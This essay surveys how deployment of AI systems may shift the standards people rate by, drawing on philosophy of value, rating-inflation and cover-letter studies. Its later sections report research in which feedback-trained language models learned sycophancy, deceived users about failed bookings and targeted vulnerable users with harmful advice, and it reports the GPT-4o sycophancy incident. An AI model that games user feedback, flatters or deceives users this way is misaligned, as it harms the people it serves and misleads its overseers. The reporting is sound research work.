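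4. A widely used AI system can change such a practice.
5. So the system can change which behaviour belongs to the kind, as well as what people believe about it.
6. A system that learns these values from feedback is supposed to promote whatever belongs to the kind.
7. So deploying the system can change its own target.

The rule-following literature supports premise 2, although much of it is about language rather than value. Searle and Haslanger show how premise 3 can be true of money and landlords, but most of the disagreement is about whether it extends to sincerity or friendship. Hacking, van de Poel and Kudina make premise 4 plausible for classifications and technologies in general. How often AI systems have changed rating standards is an empirical question.

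An instruction to pay in legal tender stays the same when a country adopts a new currency, although different notes now satisfy it. A critic could object that a change in rating practice likewise leaves the target the same and changes only what satisfies it. But a reward model learns scores from examples of what satisfied the instruction under the old practice, not from the instruction itself, so it would still give high scores to payments in the old notes. A better learner might represent the instruction itself, but it would still need information about the current practice to determine which notes to use.

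### Two losses in the apology example

Causal dependence alone is enough to produce the numbers in the apology example. Effort is a fact about the sender, and a recording of the friend writing the letter would give recipients the evidence of it that length no longer provides.

Now suppose the recipient knows how the letter came about. The friend asked the assistant for a draft, read it twice, added a sentence about a holiday they had shared, and meant every word. More information about what the friend did won't settle whether this is a sincere apology or closer to signing a printed card. Where everyone writes their own letters, using a draft may count as avoiding the recipient. Where everyone uses an assistant, checking the letter and choosing to send it may count as apologising properly, and a handwritten letter may even seem showy. If the same act, with the same feelings behind it, is a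 full apology under one practice but not under the other, its dependence on the practice is constitutive.

| | Causal dependence | Constitutive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What the launch changes | What recipients can infer about effort | Which acts count as a sincere apology |
| What a fully informed recipient says | The same as before the launch | Something different, or nothing definite |
| What would repair the loss | Better evidence about how the sender wrote the letter | A shared practice that settles the new cases |

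Even here, social practice determines only part of what counts as sincere. A friend who apologizes without regret isn't sincere under any practice. But two friends who feel the same regret may disagree about what they owe the person they forgot, and they learned their views on this from other people.

### Norms for roles and reasons behind values

If the constitutive argument is right, a reward model lacks the standard that raters were applying, and collecting more comparisons doesn't supply it directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should instead meet norms suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those norms. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant, which can differ from what a particular user wants at a particular moment. The paper also criticises current methods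 for treating judgements made under a specific norm as overall preferences. A single score doesn't show whether a rater who chose the long apology was judging its sincerity, judging its prose, or just enjoying the flattery.

Role norms suit the apology example because recipients have a stake in the letters even though they never chose the product. They could insist that an assistant never invent a memory to make its user sound sorry. But roles are also social practices, so people had no settled expectations of an AI letter-writer before one existed, and using one would change what they expect of human secretaries and friends. They would therefore need to keep negotiating the norms after launch.

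*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how systems represent values. It argues that preference data mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether they do so from ambition or under pressure from others. Preferences also leave out reasons, so a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste. Written principles have different weaknesses. An automated moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one, because the rule doesn't record that using the word has become a different act among them.

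Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value as an alternative. A thick concept, such as "cruel" or "courteous", both describes and evaluates, while a thin one, such as "good", only evaluates. A thick model would give values a structure, somewhat as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says. It should distinguish values from passing impulses, represent norms that people hold together, and keep the reasons for a value so that a system can apply it to new cases. A thick model of the apology might record that people value length because it shows effort, and effort because it shows that the sender takes the friendship seriously. When length no longer shows effort, the learner could drop length from the model and keep the rest.

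"Full-stack" alignment also covers the institutions around the system. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system tracks a person's wish for connection as engagement, the company reports it as daily users, and the market counts it as revenue. Each step loses some of what the person wanted. A letter-writing company that measures success by messages sent would count the flood of apologies as a success, so a better reward model might not change what it builds. Messaging services might have to help restore a way to show effort, for example by letting senders show how much of a letter they wrote.

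Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. These models also seem better suited to causal dependence than to constitutive dependence. The recorded chain of reasons ends with "takes the friendship seriously", and people need a practice to decide whether editing a draft counts as taking it seriously. A model that stored today's answer would go out of date like any other record, but if it included reasons, designers could at least see which question to ask again.

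### What annotators are for

How a designer should respond to a changed practice also depends on what the annotators were supposed to contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about independent facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose decisions give designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

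When annotators extend the designers' judgement, a change in public practice doesn't by itself change the target. OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example, since the paper on it describes the models as aligned to the researchers' preferences. Coyne notes that OpenAI's screening counted against annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Suppose a letter-writing company used the same threshold with an answer key from before its launch, on which the long apology is always better. An annotator who now finds the two letters equally good would match the key about half the time and fall below the threshold, so the company would screen out the people who had noticed the change. Designers also send and receive apologies, so their judgement may come to differ from the key they wrote.

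When annotators provide evidence about an independent fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, a change in practice can make them better or worse at judging the fact, but it can't change the fact itself. Coyne contrasts such facts with standards that a community's beliefs or values constitute, such as whether an expression is offensive. When such a standard changes, the labels from before and after the change can each be accurate for their own time. Even if the system caused the change, the newer labels are good evidence of the current standard, though they aren't evidence that the change was welcome.

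Under the authority model, Coyne compares annotators to a small legislature, which may have to vote again when a practice changes. A panel that approved assistant-written apologies when they were rare didn't approve of everyone sending them. The company could draw a new panel, but if most of the population has used the product for years, the company will have helped form the panel's opinions. That weakens the panel's independence even if its members represent the population perfectly. Still, a panel with authority, unlike a source of evidence, can decide that the practice should change direction, for example by requiring assistants to disclose their part in a letter.

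Many instructions leave annotators unsure which role they have. OpenAI asked its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, each with its own rules for choosing annotators and checking their work. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable check when they are judging facts or applying the designers' standard, but a poor one when they are reporting community preferences, because disagreement is then part of what the designers are trying to measure. Agreement may be especially misleading while a practice is changing, because annotators who learned the new standard early will look like outliers, and a company that removes them will take longer to discover the change.

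### The realist reply

Moral realists hold that some things are good or wrong regardless of anyone's practices and attitudes. They can say that the apology assistant changed people's access to a value but not the value itself. On their view, a friend who edits a draft either shows proper regard for the recipient or doesn't, and a confused practice only makes it harder to tell which. A realist might similarly say that the Harvard committee found a better test for what death had been all along.

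Realists can explain how a whole society can be wrong. When people rejected slavery, they thought they were correcting a terrible mistake. If practice alone settled what was right, earlier slaveholding societies would have been correct by the only standard available to them. Realists can also explain how a community can lose the ability to recognise a value. The philosopher John McDowell argues that we don't refute objective values by imagining a world where we can't recognise goodness. If years of automated letters left people unable to recognise sincerity, a realist could say that sincerity was still there.

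This reply leaves realists to explain why values move people. López de Sa (2006) argues that realism about values can't explain their connection with motivation, even when it defines values through people's dispositions. McDowell answers that someone can defend objective values without claiming that they would move a person who is blind to them.

The realist reply is convincing about slavery but less so about apologies, which may depend on convention much as checkmate depends on the rules of chess. The best realist position seems to be that the basic value, such as respect for one's friends, is independent of practice, while conventions determine what expresses it. Premise 3 then fails for respect but can still hold for sincere apologies. On this view, a designer has a stable aim but can't use "show respect" to rank the two letters without knowing what they mean to the recipient. A realist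 designer therefore has to follow the practice too. When ratings change, the designer also has to work out whether the raters now understand the value better or worse, and realism implies that there is an answer without providing a way to find it.

### Fixing words to present responses

Another reply accepts that values depend on people's responses, but ties them to responses that the system can't change. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne, 1995) gives the simple version for morality, which is that an action is wrong if specified people would disapprove of it when considering it under specified conditions.

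If wrongness depends on people's responses, it matters whose responses count. Suppose a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torture for fun. If the responses that count are those of the people of the time, torture for fun would become permissible. Vallentyne calls this the problem of depraved reactions. It is less severe if the people must be informed, rational and benevolent, as long as the atmosphere hasn't affected those qualities too. A "rigid" account avoids the problem by using one fixed set of responses to judge actions at every time and in every possible world. If those are our actual present responses, torture for fun is wrong even where everyone enjoys it. Lewis says that his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have meant different values, but that "it comes too close for comfort".

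A designer could define "sincere apology" by how people respond before launch. The assistant could then gain nothing by changing what people approve of, as in uninfluenceable learning. Vallentyne argues that a rigid account like this is no longer response-dependent in any deep sense, and compares it to the word "water". We identify water as the clear stuff in rivers, but that stuff is H2O, and H2O would still be water if the rivers contained something else. In the same way, the fixed responses only identify whatever feature of actions produced them, and that feature then determines what is right. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism.

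The responses to apologies might pick out any of three features, and the choices from before launch fit all three, just as your past sums fit both plus and quus. If the feature is length, the designer is committed to long letters forever. If it is effort, the account gives the answer that most people would want. If it is that the sender did what friends in this community expect of one another, fixing the responses doesn't fix the target, because the expectations can still change. Similarly, today's responses to banknotes pick out acceptance as payment, and a note can stop being accepted even if we fix those responses.

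"Present" also refers to a later date each time a company retrains its system, so fixing the terms again at every retraining would allow the same slow drift as a baseline that moves with each decision. Fixing terms to actual responses protects against a system gaining approval by corrupting the people who give it, but not against changes in a practice that the value itself refers to.

### Politeness and pain

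One could reply more modestly that the constitutive argument holds for politeness, and perhaps for friendship, but not for suffering. A person with a broken leg is in pain whether or not anyone around them has a word for it. A change in practice could teach people to ignore the pain or call it something else, but the leg would still hurt. What "+" refers to depends on how people use it, and the same may be true of "suffering", but usage doesn't determine the sum of 68 and 57 or whether someone is suffering.

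This reply seems correct, and it shows why "practice fixes what value words mean" does not imply "practice fixes what is valuable". It also gives designers something to measure while a practice is changing. For example, a company can find out whether people who receive automated apologies feel lonelier, even if nobody can say any more what counts as a sincere apology.

Many values depend only partly on social practice. An insult hurts because of what it means, so a change in practice can make a harmless word hurtful, but the hurt is real whether or not anyone agrees that it occurred. Pain also has a different significance in a hard training session than in a beating. A defender of the fourth view could say that practice helps determine when causing pain wrongs a person. That may be true of contact sports, where players accept rules about how they may hurt one another, but it is hard to believe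 about torture.

Premise 3 covers only some kinds of value, so the modest reply narrows the argument's scope without refuting it. This limit may matter less for RLHF than for ethics in general, because preference tuning deals largely with tone, tact and style, which depend heavily on social practice. But raters' comparisons also include judgements about harm. A single reward score can't distinguish a response that raters found rude from one that would injure somebody, so a designer who accepts the modest reply has to ask raters about rudeness and harm separately.

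## Does deployment change the standards people rate by?

On all four views, feedback can change after a launch, but the expected changes differ. Retraining works best if people's standards respond to the model weakly enough that both eventually stop changing. Designers who give a learner no incentive to influence people hope that ordinary use will leave people's standards mostly unchanged. Those who want to judge which changes should count expect people to want different things, through learning or manipulation. And if ratings get their meaning from social practice, people who never use a system may come to rate the same text differently, even though what they want hasn't changed.

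The evidence comes mainly from psychology experiments, online marketplaces and hiring, and some of it involves no AI.

### When bad examples become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people often widen a concept when examples of it become rare. In one experiment, people saw dots ranging in colour from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical. The effect persisted even when the experimenters warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

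A successful assistant could create similar conditions. If training removes most of its rude replies, annotators who rarely see rudeness may start to label curt replies as rude. The next reward model would then learn a stricter standard that no annotator decided to adopt.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss one explanation, range–frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the other items. Suppose replies are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in rudeness, and an annotator averages the two measures with equal weight. A reply at 4 is 40% of the way up the range and ruder than 40% of the replies, so it scores 0.40. If 90% of replies now fall below 5, still evenly spread, it is ruder than 72% of them, and its score rises to 0.56. An annotator who calls anything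 above 0.50 rude will now call the same reply rude. The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to add more extreme examples of the rare category. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which this reduced or eliminated the effect.

This problem affects comparisons less than labels. If the threshold for rudeness falls from 5 to 3, a reply at 4 becomes rude, but it is still ruder than a reply at 2. The shift matters when annotators label single replies as harmful or acceptable, or when they can reject both replies in a pair. It can also reverse a comparison if annotators treat rudeness as disqualifying, because a helpful reply that now counts as rude will lose to a polite but useless one.

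Telling people whether they were right can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed 51 people who judged whether dots were blue, with and without feedback. In both conditions, 50% of the first 200 dots and 10% of the next 400 came from the blue half of the colour range. Without feedback, people called more dots blue once blue ones were rare. When they were told after each answer whether it was correct, they called fewer dots blue. They could tell the colours apart about as well as before, so the main change was in where they set the boundary for blue.

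Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they rarely answer "blue" any more and compensate by saying it more often, while people with feedback notice their mistakes. Suppose a person with feedback gets 10% of each colour wrong. When half of 100 dots are blue, they miss five blue dots and wrongly call five others blue. When only a tenth are blue, they miss one and wrongly call nine others blue, so they learn from the feedback to say "blue" less often.

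A second experiment, with 48 people and a range of rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback did not widen the concept when the feedback stopped. They seemed to keep the cautious standard they had just learned. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who became more cautious about rare matches when they got feedback but did not shift in either direction without it.

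Annotators of AI outputs probably work somewhere between these conditions. Some companies check their annotators' labels against an answer key, while others only collect opinions. The same drop in rude replies could therefore make one company's annotators call more replies rude and another's call fewer. This is uncertain because Lyu and colleagues say the effects of occasional feedback are unknown, and none of these experiments used annotators of AI outputs. Feedback also makes people use the experimenter's definition of "blue", so when annotators judge rudeness, it would make them use the definition of whoever wrote the answer key.

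Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the widening effect is universal. They point to studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that it depends on what people have learned about a category. They also trained a small neural network on 500 examples divided evenly between two categories and 500 in which one category made up 10%. When tested on similarly unbalanced data, the network recognised every member of the common category but only 61% of the rare one, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found in people. This is weaker evidence about people than it might seem, because the network learned from correct labels and so resembles the people who got feedback, who also became reluctant to use the rare category.

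People's rating standards can shift within a single session, and the direction depends on how the experimenter runs the session. No AI caused these shifts, but they suggest that an assistant could plausibly change its raters' standards just by improving.

### Five stars for everyone

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for remote work and rate them afterwards. The share of workers receiving five stars, the top rating, rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Employers might have become happier with the work, or they might have lowered their standards. To find out which, Filippas and colleagues looked for other measures of satisfaction.

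For ten months, the site also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers could see. Over that period, average private ratings fell while average public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars out of five.

The private ratings covered only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues also used employers' written comments. They trained a model to predict stars from the text of early comments, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose over the six years, but much less than the actual ratings did. They concluded that lower standards caused more than half of the increase in actual ratings. The true share could be higher, because employers may have come to write more warmly about the same quality of work. As a simpler check,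 they compared the ratings given with identical sentences in two periods and found higher ratings in the later one.

An earlier draft by Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35–45% of the increase in ratings to lower standards. The published article, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), reports rising ratings in five marketplaces and, for the one with detailed data, attributes "much of" the increase to inflation.

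A general reluctance to give bad ratings could explain why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. In their summary of the published article, Filippas and colleagues attribute the pressure to rate highly to employers' wish not to harm workers. The harm done by any given rating grows over time. When only a third of workers got five stars, many others also got less than five, but once 85% get five stars, a worker with four is in the bottom 15%. An employer who would once have given four stars now gives five to avoid that harm, which makes four stars rarer and more harmful. In the 2019 paper's mathematical model, the only stable outcome is that everyone gets a good rating, regardless of how well they worked.

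The site then unintentionally tested this explanation when it began showing future employers the private ratings. It averaged them in batches so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. The ratings started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The ratings rose despite the anonymity because they now affected workers' prospects.

AI played no part in this, and the mechanism may not transfer well to paid annotators, who have less reason to avoid giving a bad rating to a chatbot than to a freelancer. It could apply where a rating affects a person, for example when customers rate a support worker who uses an assistant. But the study shows that a rating's meaning can change without a comparable change in what people want. Four stars became a bad rating because of how other employers used it. A reward model retrained on the latest public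 ratings would predict them well, but its scores would wrongly indicate that nearly everyone was delighted.

### The value of a tailored letter

The cover letter is the closest real counterpart to the long apology. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application contained a short letter and a price. A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the job. A letter that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

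Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as lowering their price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as lowering the price by $14.85. The drop looks larger for a fixed gap in scores, because scores had also become more spread out. Suppose an employer hires one of two applicants who are identical except that one's letter scores seven points higher, roughly the gap between a typical letter from before ChatGPT and one by the site's own AI writing tool. The applicant with the better letter would be hired 66% of the time under the earlier estimates and 56% under the later ones. These percentages come from the same formula that turns reward gaps into choices, so a reward model trained on the earlier hiring decisions would overestimate how much employers now care about a tailored letter.

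Galdin and Silbert also found that, before ChatGPT, the longer a worker spent on an application, the better the letter tended to be, even among applications by the same worker. When workers used the site's AI tool, more time went with lower scores, so a good letter no longer indicated effort. Well-tailored letters had once predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but by 2024 they no longer did. Rating inflation can't easily explain this change, because the time a worker spent on the application still predicted that outcome almost as well as before.

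This comparison of two periods doesn't isolate the effect of AI. For example, average applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and more of them came from newcomers. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer by studying the launch of the site's writing tool on 19 April 2023. The site gave no advance notice and offered the tool only to workers on certain paid plans, so Cui and colleagues could compare workers with and without access. Access raised the similarity between letters and job posts by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31.

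After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 51.8%. The drop began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the link also weakened for letters written without it. The link between replies and workers' past record on the site grew 22% stronger. AI very probably caused the change, but the site's tool may not have caused all of it, because GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and this part of the study has no comparison market that AI didn't reach.

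*Labor market signals* (2026) also supports this, with two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. Learning that applicants were using language models was enough to make recruiters place more value on high-quality letters written by people. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers couldn't reliably tell which letters a person had written, which may be why careful writers lost out there too.

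Galdin and Silbert simulate hiring when letters carry no information. In their simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the months after the launch, but those totals could stay the same while employers hired different people.

The cover letters provide evidence on three of the disagreements. The writing tool had no incentive to change employers' standards, but they changed anyway. Employers appear to have learned something true about the letters, which makes it hard to call the change illegitimate, even though honest workers lost a way to stand out. Letters written without the tool also lost value, as we would expect if a text's meaning depends on how other people produce such texts. But this dependence is only causal. An employer who knew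 how long each applicant had spent could still use that information, and nothing in these studies suggests that the launch changed what counts as a good worker.

### Opinions and topics

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with a language model can influence people's opinions, and Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that interacting with an AI system can amplify people's biases. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, cite both as experimental evidence for a feedback loop, but object that most work of this kind measures only AI's influence on people, often in artificial tasks such as sorting images into two classes. Evidence that AI changed people's opinions also doesn't show that they would rate an assistant's replies by a different standard, although a bias in sorting images is closer to a changed standard than a new political opinion is.

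Qiu and colleagues study influence in both directions. In their mathematical model, many people consult one AI system, which also learns from them. The system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. With N − 1 people, each round trip through the system multiplies this recycled confidence by

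(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence builds up at a steady rate, and the group locks in a false belief. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but they acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the system's weight for each person shrinks to 1/(N − 1), the product equals λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the system more than themselves.

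They looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. If new versions learn from people and then reinforce what they learned, this variety should start to fall faster whenever a new version arrives.

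The results are mixed. The variety of users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data. Among the most active 1% of users, variety was lower after updates in all six analyses, but the result was statistically significant in only two. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. They also had to assume that the new versions had learned from people similar to WildChat's users.

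Even if new versions did cause the drops, the study measured what people wrote about, not how they rate answers. People could bring fewer moral topics to a chatbot and still judge every answer by the same standards. That would be covariate shift, a change in which outputs get rated.

### What a test of changed meaning would need

The studies differ both in what changed and in whether AI caused it.

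| Evidence | Did AI cause the change? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, faces and requests (Levari and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues) | No AI involved | The threshold for using a word, and so what the label expresses |
| Marketplace ratings (Filippas and colleagues) | No AI involved | What a given number of stars expresses |
| Cover letters (Galdin and Silbert; Cui and colleagues) | Very probably | What a tailored letter indicates, and so what choosing it expresses |
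| Co-writing and judgement experiments | Yes, in the laboratory | People's opinions and biases |
| WildChat (Qiu and colleagues) | Uncertain | The topics people raise, and perhaps their beliefs |

There is good evidence that the meaning of a rating can change and that AI can change what a text indicates, but none of these studies shows a deployed assistant changing the meaning of the ratings that train it.

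To test whether deployment changes the standards people rate by, a study would need to have raters judge the same texts before and after a launch, so that new outputs couldn't explain any change in their ratings. The company would also have to launch the product in randomly chosen communities and not in others, because a launch also affects non-users in the same community.

Some raters would also need to know how each text was written. In the apology example, suppose these raters know that the long letter took real effort and the short one took none. If they put a value of 2 on effort, they choose the long letter 88% of the time. If the launch changed only what length indicates, they would still choose it 88% of the time afterwards, while raters without this information would move from 73% to 50%. If people had stopped caring about effort, both groups would end up at 50%. To detect a constitutive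 change, the study would have to ask informed raters in both sets of communities whether a letter that a friend edited but didn't draft is a sincere apology.

The researchers would also have to make sure that the ratings come from people. An annotator who asks a language model to choose between two replies passes on the model's standard. If the provider then updated that model, the annotator's ratings of the same texts could change even though no person's standards had, and the researchers might mistake this for an effect of the launch. They could check for this by having some raters work under supervision and comparing their ratings with the other raters'.

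## Does training on user feedback teach systems to influence users?

The writing tool on Freelancer.com changed how employers read a good letter without being rewarded for it. But training an assistant on its users' ratings could reinforce ways of influencing them that would otherwise have been accidental.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with an apology letter and can give each reply a thumbs-up. The assistant might praise a weak draft because the user already enjoys praise. It might claim to have sent the letter when sending failed, misleading the user, who would take back the thumbs-up on learning the truth. Or it might praise every draft for months, until the user resents criticism they would once have welcomed. Only the last case changes what the user approves of, but counting thumbs-up doesn't reveal which case occurred.

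### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

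The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need pairs. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users. The researchers used the highest-rated one-sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad ones. They then updated the model to make replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less so. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

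| Conversation | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a flight or a table | Not hearing about an error (the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this) | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying gambling | Taking the step, which the user enjoys, so that later replies get higher ratings | To leave out the dangers, so that more users take the step |
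| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

In the therapy and political conversations, the model pleased users without changing them, and in the booking conversations it misled them. The advice on risky steps comes closest to changing the user, because the later rating depends on what the user did after the first reply, and the model learned that connection in training. But the simulated user's instructions stayed the same throughout and every conversation began with a new user, so the model changed what users did, and therefore how they felt, but not the standard they used to rate it. Williams and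 colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They keep the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people wouldn't give good feedback to a therapy chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to take drugs, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage drug use in those users while giving the others sound advice.

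The model could also learn to target gameable users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another run, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had from profiles that mentioned gullibility. When both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, the model could only tell them apart during the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

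This is good evidence that the reward produced the influence, since an accidental side effect of training would not depend on a user's favourite colour. As in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the model didn't have to plan anything. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes alongside a plan to deceive them. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

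A made-up example shows how targeting gameable users can raise ratings. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 5, while everyone else rates them at 2 and 8. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement gets a higher average rating than honest advice only when over 60% of users are gameable. If it can, encouraging the gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice gets the highest average, however few users are gameable. With 2% gameable, targeting them raises the average from 7.94 to 8.02, and a company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

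Paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators on factual and coding questions, so the evidence that models learn to mislead raters doesn't come only from simulations.

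### Remedies that partly backfired

Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training did little to remedy the problem in the therapy conversations, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. The filter had difficulty detecting this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding the error was deception. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most harmful replies, but the model still learned to write them from the borderline examples that remained.

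The harmful models often scored about the same as before training on public sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores didn't change at all. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy conversations safer, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have been falsely reassured.

These experiments show that if raters have a weakness, a model can learn to exploit it through training. They don't show how many real people have that weakness, because a language model simulated the gullible patient's feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, which would give a model more time to influence a user. Training became unstable, and harm didn't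 increase significantly over the short conversations, so we can't conclude much about slow influence from these results.

### Hearts from real users

Meta has tested something similar with the public. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot to predict which ones users would give a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. Putting a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

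Users rarely give hearts, so the larger increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. It should probably be wider, because the calculation treats messages as independent although one user may have sent many.

Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the larger weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

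This is clear evidence that training on real users' feedback finds what pleases them, along with quirks in when they press the button, but not that anyone's standards changed. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. This doesn't show that standards stayed the same, because those tests compared groups of users over the same period, so a shift in everyone's standards would have cancelled out.

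### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

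OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the several already used in ChatGPT's training. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The thumbs data is therefore a likely contributor, but neither account reports a test of a version trained without it.

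OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but they included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because a small group of users who tried it had liked it. The signals from users included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had also used as a reward signal, so the trial could confirm that the model pleased users but couldn't reveal that this was the problem.

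Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give testers' impressions more weight, and let personality problems block a launch even when users liked the model. It didn't say it would stop using thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

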